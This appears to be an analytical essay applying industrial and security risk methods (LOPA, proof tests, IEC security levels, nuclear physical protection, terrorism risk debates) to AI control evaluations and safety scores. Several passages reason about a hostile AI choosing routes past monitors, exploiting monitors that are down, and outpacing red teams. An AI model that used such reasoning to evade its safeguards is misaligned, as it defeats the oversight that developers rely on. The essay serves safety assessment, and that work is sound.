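An assessment made before operation can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Process plants therefore keep checking their numbers after approval, through proof tests (regular tests for hidden faults), audits and records of near misses.

A proof test keeps the PFD low by finding faults that can then be repaired, and it also checks the failure rate used to calculate the PFD. The tank's high-level switch is assumed to break 0.02 times a year, so a yearly test should find it broken about one time in 50. If about 150 yearly tests of identical switches find none broken, the owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Those tests would take 150 years with one switch or ten years with 15.

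Few sites have that much data. Bridges and colleagues describe plant staff who believe, after perhaps 20 years of operation, that their equipment is more reliable than the published figures. If a single control loop runs for 20 years without failing, that supports a claim of no more than one failure in about seven years, which is worse than the one in ten years that analysts commonly assume. Some sites also leave out failures that staff found and corrected before they caused trouble, though a PFD is supposed to include them.

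Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents do. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a demand reaches the last layer or the last two, or whenever somebody finds a layer already broken. If the last layer fails one time in 50, there will be 49 near misses at that layer for every accident, and a site that records them can estimate the danger long before anyone is hurt. Bridges and colleagues think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses per accident, but the actual figure is about two.

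The proof test is the easiest of these to copy for an AI safeguard. The developer can regularly send a known dangerous action through the live system, in a harmless form, and check whether the classifier blocks it and the reviewers respond. Software makes it possible to test often with little effort. If something silently disables the monitor twice a year, the formula for the PFD gives 0.08 with monthly tests, 0.02 with weekly tests and 0.003 with daily ones. These tests can reveal that a monitor has stopped working, but not that it has had a weak spot all along. If the developer also tunes the classifier on the test actions, the classifier will keep passing while its performance on other actions gets worse.

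Blocked actions are near misses, and developers already log them. The log leaves out dangerous actions that the classifier missed, so reviewers also have to check actions it allowed. Random checks can't rule out rare dangerous actions unless the sample is very large. If reviewers check 299 allowed actions and find nothing dangerous, the true share could still be almost 1%, which is almost 10,000 a day for a company whose agents take a million actions a day. To show that fewer than one in a million is dangerous, reviewers would have to check about three million and find nothing dangerous.

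Clymer and colleagues want auditors, possibly from outside the company, to keep monitoring a deployed system and to withdraw its certification immediately if new evidence undermines the safety case. They say a case might expire because users may discover new ways to make the system misbehave, or because a system that keeps learning may become more dangerous. A switch at a fuel depot also wears out, but its owner knows roughly how fast and can schedule tests accordingly.

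A standing red team would do the most to keep a safety score up to date, because it continues the search that produced the score. The time since it last found a stronger attack is evidence of how soon it will find another. If it has searched for six months without finding one, and discoveries come at a constant but unknown rate, the formula for software that has run without failing gives an even chance of a discovery in the next six months. A hostile AI that searches ten times as fast would have the same chance in under three weeks. If the developer replaces the classifier, the six months are no longer evidence of how soon a stronger attack will be found.

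## How conventional risk analysis treats deliberate attack

Refineries, railways and nuclear plants can face deliberate attack as well as equipment failure. Their engineers mostly leave attacks out of the PFD and assess them separately. Some of their methods are closer to a control evaluation than to LOPA.

### What the safety standards require

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard that defines the SILs, requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they list hazards. It recommends a separate threat analysis if such actions are reasonably foreseeable, but leaves the precautions to other standards. Since 2016, IEC 61511, the version for process plants, has required the owner to assess the security risks to the plant's automatic safety functions and design those functions to withstand the risks found.

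Neither standard requires the analyst to include sabotage in the PFD. An automatic shut-off can therefore have a PFD of 0.005 and a security assessment that contains no probability. The PFD is valid only if nobody has tampered with the shut-off.

European railways make the same division. CENELEC's *CLC/TS 50701* (2021), a specification for railway cybersecurity, leaves functional safety to other documents. It aims to stop intentional attacks from reducing the reliability and safety that engineers have established by other means.

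Leaving sabotage out of a LOPA can make the estimated failure rate far too low. In the worked LOPA for the tank, accidents cause an overflow once in 10,000 years. If someone deliberately disabled every layer once in 1,000 years, the tank would overflow 11 times as often as calculated. Nobody has good data on how often such sabotage happens, but the rate isn't zero for industry as a whole. *What's Security Level got to do with Safety Integrity Level?* (Braband, 2016) cites a 2014 report by the German federal agency for IT security on an attack that damaged a blast furnace and forced it to shut down.

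### Levels that describe the attacker

IEC 62443, a series of standards on IT security for industrial control systems, has four security levels. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, by the Siemens railway engineer Braband (2016), explains how they work.

| Security level | Violation to protect against | Attacker's resources and skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | Not specified | Not specified |
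| 2 | Deliberate, by simple means | Few resources, general skills | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Extended resources, knowledge of industrial control systems | High |

A system gets a separate level for each of seven requirements, such as checking users' identities, protecting the system's integrity and keeping data confidential. The result is one of 16,384 possible lists, such as (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2). Using one level for everything would be wasteful, since a safety system may need strong integrity protection but hold little confidential data.

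A system at level 3 has protections meant for an attacker with moderate resources, but nothing in the table gives the probability that such an attacker fails. In the notation used earlier for the safety score, a security level describes A, the set of attacks to defend against, but doesn't give P(no catastrophe | a) for any attack a in A.

Both scales have four levels, and Braband suggests that the authors of IEC 62443 may have chosen four because most safety standards have four. That makes it tempting to treat security level 3 as the counterpart of SIL 3. A draft of part 3-2 of the series, from August 2015, came close to this by calculating the security level from a required reduction in risk. It had three steps:

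1. Rate a threat's likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5 each, and multiply the two.
2. Divide by 4, which the draft treats as the tolerable risk.
3. Subtract a quarter, round down, and use 4 if the result is higher than 4.

A likely threat (4) with a minor impact (2) scores 8. Dividing 8 by 4 and subtracting 0.25 gives 1.75, so the system needs level 1. A possible threat (3) with a moderate impact (3) scores 9, and the same calculation gives exactly 2.

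Braband first objects that the draft multiplies ratings that only rank the categories. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Giving the categories real numerical values wouldn't fix the method either. In a typical example of this kind of scoring, he shows that two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

He also points out that the draft gives no reason for calling 4 tolerable, and that it produces one number where the series needs seven. His most relevant objection here is that the draft uses "security level" for an amount of risk reduction, while the rest of the series uses it for a type of attacker. The draft doesn't explain how the two are related, and it's hard to see how it could, because the same protections reduce risk a lot if the likely attackers are all amateurs and very little if they are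 all professionals.

Unlike the step from one SIL to the next, the step from security level 2 to level 3 has no fixed size.

Braband calls the draft's approach dangerous because it lets people skip the qualitative thinking. He would start a safety system at level 1 for all seven requirements, go through the threat scenarios, and identify the weakness that makes each unacceptable scenario possible. If the weakness is in user authentication, the analyst raises the levels for authentication and reassesses every scenario, since a change made for one may affect the others.

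Ladkin (2017) was blunter in *"Security Risk" and Probability*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He responded to yet another attempt to make the two scales equivalent with "Please, stop it, people!" The attempts have continued. *Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security, and Their Interdependencies* (Hollerer, 2022) uses both scales in a risk calculation, together with a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Kosmowski (2019) determines the SIL first and then checks whether it is still valid given the security level. Kosmowski's approach seems easier to defend than converting one scale into the other, because a shut-off that any visitor could disable should not be given the SIL that its hardware alone would justify.

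Martyn (2017), replying to Ladkin, listed things that security risk depends on, including whether an attacker is already inside the system. He would assume that every system of national importance is already compromised unless there is strong proof that it isn't. Control evaluations make a similar assumption about the AI.

### Guards who have to arrive in time

Nuclear sites use physical protection, meaning sensors, barriers and guards, against people who want to steal nuclear material or sabotage the plant. The standard measure of its effectiveness is

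P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means that guards reach the attackers before they finish. Neutralisation means that the guards, having reached them, defeat them.

An alarm counts toward interruption only if the remaining barriers will delay the attackers for longer than the guards need to arrive. If the guards need five minutes, an alarm that sounds with three minutes of delay left is too late. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an alarm brings the guards in time, and the guards then win 90% of the time. The protection works with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so attackers succeed 14.5% of the time.

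Unlike LOPA, this calculation multiplies probabilities of success, because the guards must both arrive and win. If each works 90% of the time, two independent layers prevent 99% of accidents, but two stages that must both succeed stop only 81% of attacks.

The formula for physical protection doesn't assume independence, because its second term is the probability that the guards win given that they arrive. But the analyst has to estimate that term from the attacks the guards reach in time, rather than from an average attack.

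Attackers can choose their route, so analysts repeat the calculation for different routes and focus on the one with the lowest result. Analysts also need to know who is attacking, so a government authority writes a design-basis threat. This describes the attackers that the site must be able to withstand, with details such as their number, equipment and training, and whether an insider helps them. Mock attackers then test the guards in exercises.

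To calculate risk, an analyst would multiply the frequency of attacks by the probability that the protection fails and by the resulting harm. The frequency is usually unknown, so analysts often assume that an attack occurs and report a conditional risk. *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World*, an opinion article in *Industrial Cyber*, similarly argues that there have been too few computer attacks on industrial plants to estimate a reliable unconditional probability, and that analysts need different methods.

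The terms match those of a control evaluation fairly well.

| Nuclear physical protection | Control evaluation |
|---|---|
| The attack takes place | The AI follows an attack policy |
| Attackers described in the design-basis threat | The set of attack policies, A |
| The most vulnerable route | The strongest attack policy found |
| Mock attackers in an exercise | The red team |
| Theft or sabotage | The outcome the testers define as a catastrophe |
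| Probability of interruption | Part of the safety score, seldom separate |
| Probability of neutralisation | Part of the safety score, seldom separate |
| Probability that the protection is effective | Safety score |

The second row shows the biggest difference. A nuclear site doesn't choose its own design-basis threat, so two sites in the same country can compare results against the same attackers. No public authority has written an equivalent for AI control, and each developer's red team decides what to assume the AI could know and do. But the nuclear calculation leaves out attackers stronger than those in the design-basis threat, so a site can score well and still be easy for them to attack.

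Control evaluations could borrow from the last three rows by dividing a safety score between successive stages, though testers can't divide it among overlapping safeguards. A tester could report how often somebody notices an attack in time, and how often the response works once somebody has noticed. If the first figure is 0.99 and the second is 0.6, the developer needs a better way to stop the AI, and another classifier would add almost nothing.

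Modeling an attack as a route past barriers and a race against guards suits outsiders better than insiders. Someone who works at the site may pass the barriers legitimately every morning and spread a theft over months, so timing a race against the guards is of little use to the analyst. An AI agent with access to a company's systems is in the same position as an insider.

### A national assessment that treated choices as chance

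The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk, in 2006. The assessment used an event tree that ran from a group's decision to attack through to the consequences. Experts gave a probability for each step, including the terrorists' choice of target and weapon.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment at the department's request. Its 2008 report includes a chapter on modelling terrorists, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The committee objected that the tree treated deliberate decisions as random events. The probability that terrorists would choose an attack did not depend on how much harm it would do, even though they would choose it to cause harm.

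Five members of the committee made the case to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as the weapon, and multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant.

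That example doesn't show that the tree's total probability is too small, because any fully specified scenario has a small probability and an event tree adds up thousands of them. The committee's objection about harm is stronger. If terrorists prefer the most harmful branches, the tree puts too much of its probability on the others and underestimates the total expected harm.

The National Research Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it, and proposed three other methods. One was a decision tree in which the terrorists take the option with the most expected damage at each choice. It also drops the stages for how often groups attack and whether they attack again, so it calculates a conditional risk, as a safety score does.

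In another of the methods, the defender first invests in protection, the attacker then sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack still available, and the defender finally limits the damage with whatever is in place. The committee calls this very conservative and defends it as good management. It also notes that if the terrorists want something other than the greatest number of deaths, the defender does better than the model predicts. A worst-case failure probability is an upper limit on the average for the same reason.

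The committee also recommended red teams as a cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked. But it warned that a red team only reveals vulnerabilities and doesn't directly show which defence most deserves funding.

The department disputed the report before its final publication. In May 2008, it wrote to the president of the National Academies about the recommendation to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries, and attached a poll of risk experts by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt (DHS, 2008). Ezell and von Winterfeldt also answered Parnell and colleagues in a journal with *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (2009). They then wrote the fullest defence of the department's approach with three others. Gerald Brown, one of the committee members who had written with Parnell, and Tony Cox, a risk consultant, replied to that defence.

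### Can experts estimate the chance of an attack?

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, start from a common formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

The middle term corresponds to 1 minus the safety score. The first term has no counterpart in a control evaluation, and Ezell and colleagues agree that it is the hardest to estimate. They argue for estimating it anyway because officials already act on judgements about what enemies will do. Intelligence analysts express those judgements in words, which are easy to misread.

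In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". The State Department took this to mean well below even odds, but the official in charge had meant a 65% chance. When he asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The analysts had worked on the same document and agreed on its wording, yet the odds they had in mind differed by a factor of 16. This disagreement is a good reason to write down numbers, though it is also evidence against trusting them.

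Ezell and colleagues think experts judge relative likelihood better than absolute probability. For example, an expert may find it hard to estimate the probability of one type of attack in the next ten years, but easier to judge that it is more likely than another because it is technically simpler. A ranking can help someone decide which target to protect first, but it doesn't provide the yearly frequency that a LOPA needs.

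Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, are much more pessimistic about expert judgement. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as showing that experts' probabilities for what other nations, fighters and political leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

### Does it matter what the attacker knows?

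Ezell and colleagues assume that every probability depends on what the person assigning it knows, and they see "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox's main objection is that a terrorist acts on what the terrorist knows, and can find out more before acting.

They illustrate this with two possible attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so will choose whichever attack is more likely to work.

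In the ordinary analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to work, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which the defender has left unprotected. Heavy protection against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection against both saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% led to the wrong decision even though they were correct.

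The table gives the expected deaths for each defence. In the last column, the attacker can find out whether each attack would work, uses A if both would, and does not attack if neither would.

| Defence | Attacker can find out nothing | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
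| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for a defender who doesn't know which column applies. The defender picks the row whose worst figure is lowest, which here means protecting lightly against both. This is the minimax reasoning behind the safety score, except that the defender minimises an expected loss over several possible attackers.

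Their figures don't support their further claim that the defender's risk in this example is lowest when the attacker can check both attacks, because the attacker then calls off attacks that would fail. The probability of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, whereas an attacker who can find out nothing always attacks and succeeds only 60% of the time. In the table, the best defence against the fully informed attacker also leaves more expected deaths, 144,000 compared with 60,000 for the best defence against the uninformed one.

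Records of past attacks can mislead a defender for a related reason. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender has a long record of both types of attack but doesn't know that some attackers belong to an elite group.

| Who attacked | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
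| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite nearly always used it. The defender sees only that row and concludes that A is the greater weakness. If the defender strengthens protection against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An AI developer who pools red-team results from strong and weak models could make the same mistake.

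### Does the estimate change the attack?

Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating the probabilities for today's defences and re-estimating them whenever the defences change. They admit the second estimate is uncertain, because it is nearly impossible to tell whether the terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans. They would therefore show officials both estimates side by side.

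Brown and Cox think this misses the case in which terrorists respond to the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. One attacker might avoid the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as unlikely to work, and choose the third. The two attacks the experts considered most likely would then have no chance of happening. Another attacker might trust the experts' judgement about what would work and choose the top one, so the top-ranked attack would happen even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

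Secrecy would prevent this, but not the problem posed by the attacker's own research. The biggest decisions would also be hard to keep secret. The National Research Council assumes that attackers can see large defence investments, and those investments reveal much about the estimates behind them.

### The exchange of letters

Ezell and his colleague Andrew Collins answered in *Letter to the Editor* (2011). Brown and Cox responded in the same issue with *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), which quotes the letter's main points and disputes them.

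Ezell and Collins called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for information that terrorists have and analysts lack. This is true, but analysts can account for the possibility that terrorists have such information. Brown and Cox do this themselves when they work out what happens if the attacker can check attack B.

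Ezell and Collins also objected that toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both points are correct. The examples refute the idea that ordinary probability estimates are always a sound basis for choosing defences, but they don't show that robust optimisation would do better on a real national assessment with hundreds of uncertain inputs.

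Ezell and Collins, discussing whether experts can forecast, pointed to a military programme for predicting international crises that had standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that programme, which found that its researchers could come close to those standards with a naive model that relied heavily on past values, such as whether a conflict was already under way. A model that only projects the past forward misses the start and end of every conflict, which are the events people want to predict. A forecast that an AI model will keep behaving as it did last month could score just as well and be unhelpful for the same reason.

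The two sides were closer on method than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues had written that no single method was likely to be enough, and Brown and Cox said that attackers' future information can be modelled. They still disagreed about whether an expert's probability of attack is good enough to use when nobody has modelled the attacker's choice. The example with two attacks is a strong reason to think it isn't, at least when attackers can learn something that would change which attack they choose. If research could only move the chance for B to 40% or 80%, and for A to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B regardless and the ordinary analysis would be correct.

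### A probability distribution over the opponent

Adversarial risk analysis keeps the probability of attack but derives it from a model of the attacker's decision. David Banks, another of Parnell's co-authors on the committee, helped develop it. One of the methods the National Research Council had already proposed is similar. It generates many random versions of what each side stands to gain or lose, solves the game for each version, and counts how often each decision is best.

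Ordinary game theory looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. To find one, the analyst usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants, or at least that both agree on the probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption and advises only the defender, who admits to being unsure about the attacker. For each possible defence, the defender goes through these steps:

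1. Write down a probability distribution for what the attacker wants and believes.
2. Draw one attacker at random from that distribution, and work out what this attacker would do on seeing the defence.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws that lead to each attack is the probability of that attack under this defence.
4. Use those probabilities to calculate the expected loss.

The defender then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

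The distribution can also cover how the attacker reasons. In the example with five ranked attacks, a defender might assign 60% to an attacker who picks the top one, 30% to one who picks the middle one, and 10% to one who picks at random. The top attack then has a probability of 62%, the middle one 32%, and the other three 2% each. An attacker who learned these numbers might reason one step further, so the defender also has to decide how many steps to allow for.

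For the earlier choice between A and B, the method's answer depends on the defender's beliefs. Suppose the attacker can either find out nothing or check B. Heavy protection against B is better if the defender believes there is more than a 37.5% chance that the attacker finds out nothing. Robust optimisation leads to light protection against both, whatever that chance is.

The method's model of an insider threat is the closest case to AI control. In it, an employer chooses safeguards, an employee who knows something about them decides whether to attack, and the employer responds to whatever it detects. The employee already has access, does useful work, and may never attack.

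Suppose the employer is worried about an employee with a grievance. An attack would succeed 1% of the time, and the employer would detect it 50% of the time. By the earlier rule for deterrence, the employee attacks if the gain from success is more than 50 times the loss from being caught. The employer doesn't know this ratio, but thinks it lies between 0.1 and 1,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. The probability of an attack is then about 33%. If the employer would detect only 5% of attacks, the employee would attack at any ratio above 5, and the probability of an attack would be about 58%.

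A safety score for a single attempt would be 0.99 in both cases. Adversarial risk analysis accounts for the employer's deterrence of attacks, which lowers the probability of a successful attack from 0.58% to 0.33%.

That credit depends on the assumed range. If the employer thought the ratio lay between 0.001 and 10, the same calculation would give no attacks with 50% detection and about 7.5% with 5% detection. An employer can compare such assumptions with past cases of employees who stole or sabotaged, and knows roughly what people want and fear. Nobody has a comparable record of what a hostile AI would want or what it would count as a loss, so the first step of the method would rest on very little evidence.

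## Whether a worst-case score can enter a risk budget

An analyst who can't model what a hostile AI would want might instead try to put m, the failure probability on the worst kind of demand (1 minus the true safety score), into the risk budget. There is a sound mathematical argument for this, because m is an upper limit on the PFD for any demand profile.

An analyst who uses m in place of the safeguards' PFD on a LOPA worksheet may therefore overestimate the accident frequency but will not underestimate it. If m is 0.02 and demands arise five times a year, the safeguards fail at most 0.1 times a year on average, whether accidents or attacks cause the demands.

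Rass proves a similar result for losses in general. If a defender prepares for an opponent who only wants to do as much harm as possible, any other opponent with the same actions available will do no more harm than that one, so the defender doesn't have to know what the opponent wants.

For the argument to work with a measured score, four things have to be true:

- The attacks considered cover everything the AI could do.
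- The measured score is close to the true worst case.
- The score and the frequency use the same unit, such as attempts or years.
- Somebody can supply a frequency for the initiating event.

### Attacks that nobody listed

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI, gives reason to doubt that a list of attacks can be complete. It names the inability to fill in the set of possible catastrophes as the central limitation of current risk analysis, and describes many of the risks as "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts".

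Analysts also leave some scenarios out on purpose. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to turn measurements of an AI model's abilities into a yearly risk. For cyber attacks, they get 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They keep a much smaller set, mostly attacks that have been common in the past or that experts find plausible, plus a few novel ones. Leaving out the rest is sensible for a forecast but would be a mistake in a worst-case limit, because an opponent is free to choose one of the dropped combinations.

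Leaving an attack off the list can add far more to the failure probability than leaving off a rare kind of accident, which still happens only at its natural rate. Suppose the safeguards fail 2% of the time against the strongest listed attack, but there is a 5% chance that a hostile AI knows an unlisted attack that always works. The failure probability is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069, more than three times the measured 2%. To keep it below 0.022, the chance of such an attack would have to be about 0.2% or less. By the earlier calculation, even 29 separate red teams that all found nothing would only put the chance of the next team succeeding below 10%.

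### A lower limit where the budget needs an upper one

Apart from chance variation in the test results, the success rate of a red team's best attack gives only a lower limit on m, but the argument for including the score in a risk budget requires an upper limit.

The check with one weak spot has a PFD of 0.0019 and an m of 0.9. A red team that overlooked the weak spot would see only the 0.1% miss rate on common actions and report a safety score of 0.999, and the analyst would enter 0.001 on the worksheet. That figure is 900 times too low for an opponent who knows the weak spot. It also understates the risk from accidents, because it is about half the true PFD.

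Rounding up doesn't solve this. With LOPA's usual factor of ten, the entry would be 0.01, still 90 times too low. A safety margin works when people know roughly how wrong their estimates tend to be, and nobody has a record of that for red teams.

### Attempts, years and shares of time

Suppose the 0.02 is the probability of failure per attempt, and a hostile AI makes 12 attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in the year is 0.22, so an analyst who reads 0.02 as a yearly figure is wrong by a factor of about 11. Multiplying 0.02 by the 12 attempts gives 0.24, which is an upper limit even if the attempts aren't independent.

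*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) is an attempt to include attacks in a LOPA, and it has a subtler version of the problem. The researchers analyze a chemical reactor whose overflow could kill two or more people. The reactor is simulated, but its control system is real equipment at Qatar University. They accept one overflow in a million years.

The reactor's automatic shut-off has to reduce the risk 113-fold if the analyst ignores attacks, and 500-fold if the analyst includes them. The second figure is based on a 0.003 chance that a direct attack disables the shut-off, and a 0.0426 chance that an attacker who controls the plant's ordinary control system can disable the shut-off from there. Because the two systems exchange data, Tantawy and colleagues calculate their joint failure instead of multiplying their separate failure probabilities. They find that if the chance of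 a direct attack disabling the shut-off is above about 0.0067, attacks alone use up the whole risk budget, however reliable the hardware is.

In their formula, 0.003 is the chance that somebody has already disabled the shut-off when a fault of any kind, including an ordinary accident, makes it necessary. But they suggest getting such figures from attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attack requires, and an attack tree gives the chance that an attempt works. If somebody attacks the shut-off once in 100 years, succeeds with probability 0.003, and staff repair the damage within a month, the shut-off is out of action for about 0.0000025 of the time. The formula would instead use 0.003, which is 1,200 times larger.

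A safety score invites the same error, since it too assumes an attack.

### A frequency for the attack

The reactor worksheet also needs a frequency for attacks that take over the control system. Tantawy and colleagues enter one attack per 100 years but concede that the true figure is "very difficult, if not impossible" to estimate. They suggest starting from the number of employees with access and the hours they work for insiders, and using a probability distribution that depends on things like how well known the company is for outsiders. An engineer who is reluctant to give any number can try several and see how much the result changes.

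With their formula and their other inputs, it changes a lot:

| Successful attacks on the control system | Risk reduction the shut-off must provide |
|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 500 |
| One in 20 years | About 900 |
| One in 10 years | Over 20,000 |
| One in 9 years | No shut-off is good enough |

The requirement moves from SIL 2 to SIL 4 when the estimated frequency rises from once in 100 years to once in 10. Two experts' guesses could easily differ by that much. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack diagrams, quotes the developers of one such method as saying that in computer security "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events".

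For an AI model, the initiating event could be an attack, which has a yearly frequency, or the model being hostile at all. The second needs only one probability, so it is the simplest way to test whether a worst-case score can enter a risk budget.

### What a score of 0.98 would require

Suppose the other conditions hold. If the AI is hostile, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 0.02, and the budget is one catastrophe in 100,000 years. Let h be the probability that the AI is hostile. Then

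h × 0.02 ≤ 0.00001

so h can be at most 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

A developer who would rather assume hostility sets h to 1. The failure probability then has to be 0.00001 or less, which means a safety score of 0.99999. There are compromises in between:

| Safety score for a year | Highest acceptable probability of hostility | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 20,000 | 14 |
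| 0.98 | 1 in 2,000 | 149 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 100 | About 3,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10 | About 30,000 |
| 0.99999 | Certain | About 300,000 |

Each trial has to represent a year of work under the strongest attack. If simulating a year took one day, 1,000 copies running at once would need 300 days to run the trials in the last row, and the developer couldn't change the safeguards during that time.

The second row appears to need little testing because it relies instead on a low probability that the model is hostile. Someone who started with no opinion and relied only on a track record would need 1,998 similar models, none of them hostile, to justify a probability of 1 in 2,000. Even that assumes someone would have noticed a hostile model that was waiting to act. The row for 0.999 seems the least unrealistic. It requires about 3,000 clean trials and 99% confidence that the model isn't hostile, though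 the trials still cover only attacks the red team knows.

A risk budget also means something different when many companies use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies do, and each exactly meets the limit of one catastrophe in 100,000 years. Together they should expect 0.01 catastrophes a year, the same as 1,000 fuel tanks with that limit. But the tanks have roughly a 1% chance of one explosion somewhere in a given year, while the model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing about 20 catastrophes that year. The model's catastrophes would cluster because a model that is hostile at one company is probably hostile at all of them. Regulators already set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people, so they could reasonably accept the risk from the tanks and reject the risk from the model.

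### Routes the attacker has to choose between

A LOPA adds up the results for every initiating event. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares fourteen methods for analysing accidents and attacks together, and points out that accidents and attacks call for different arithmetic. In a fault tree, which engineers use for accidents, the probability that at least one of several causes occurs is the sum of their probabilities minus the overlap. In an attack tree, a set of alternative routes takes the value of the route that is best for the attacker.

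Suppose a hostile AI has two routes to a catastrophe. One would succeed with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.015. If the AI can try only one, it takes the first, and the risk is 0.02. An analyst who added the two worst-case probabilities would overstate the risk as 0.035.

The sum is also a poor guide to spending. If the developer cuts the first route from 0.02 to 0.001, the sum falls from 0.035 to 0.016, but the AI switches to the second route, so the real risk falls only from 0.02 to 0.015. If the developer had cut the second route to 0.001 first, the sum would have fallen by 40% with no change in the real risk. Improving both routes lowers the real risk to 0.001, so whichever improvement comes second reduces it far more than the first.

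Adding the success probabilities of different attack routes can be reasonable. If the attempts are independent, an AI that can try both routes, without the first attempt interfering with the second, has a 0.0347 probability of succeeding at least once. Two hostile copies that each take a different route have the same chance that at least one succeeds.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on what they can see. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) describes a model that lists the components that have failed separately from the steps an attacker has taken. Suppose the 0.02 and 0.015 are the shares of time for which two monitors are down, each guarding one route. An attacker who can't see the monitors chooses the first route and succeeds 2% of the time. An attacker who can see them takes whichever route is open, so they succeed whenever at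 least one monitor is down, which is 3.47% of the time. This equals the fault-tree sum, even though the attacker makes only one attempt.

Before deciding whether to add the probabilities for different attack routes, an analyst has to know how many tries the attacker gets and what the attacker learns before choosing. The sum is a safe upper limit if the attacker can try each route no more than once, but it is a poor guide to which route to fix. Some methods do not distinguish attacks from failures in the calculation. In component fault trees, one of the fourteen methods that Kolb and colleagues compare, analysts mix the two freely and apply ordinary fault-tree arithmetic to both.

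### Averages in the rest of the worksheet

A row usually contains other averages besides the PFD. In the original tank calculation, Chambers also multiplied by 0.03 for the probability of calm air. That suits an accidental overfill, which can happen in any weather, but a saboteur can wait for a still night, so the 0.03 becomes 1 and the explosion frequency rises 33-fold. An analyst who replaced every PFD with a worst-case value but kept the 0.03 would miss this increase.

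A contribution to the National Academies' *Countering Urban Terrorism in Russia and the United States* (2006), the record of a workshop, recommends adding terrorist scenarios to the event trees that engineers already use for important sites. It acknowledges that this assumes emergencies develop by similar laws whether terrorists or accidents start them. The physics of a vapour cloud is the same in both cases, but the probabilities along the branches differ because an attacker may have chosen the branch.

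Mixing averages and worst cases between rows causes a different problem. Suppose a company accepts 10 catastrophes in a million years. Its accident rows add up to 6, using average PFDs. Its attack row is 9, using a probability of hostility and the worst-case failure probability. The total of 15 is over the limit, and the company can afford one of two upgrades:

| | Accident rows | Attack row | Total |
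|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Upgrade against accidents | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Upgrade against attacks | 6 | 4 | 10 |

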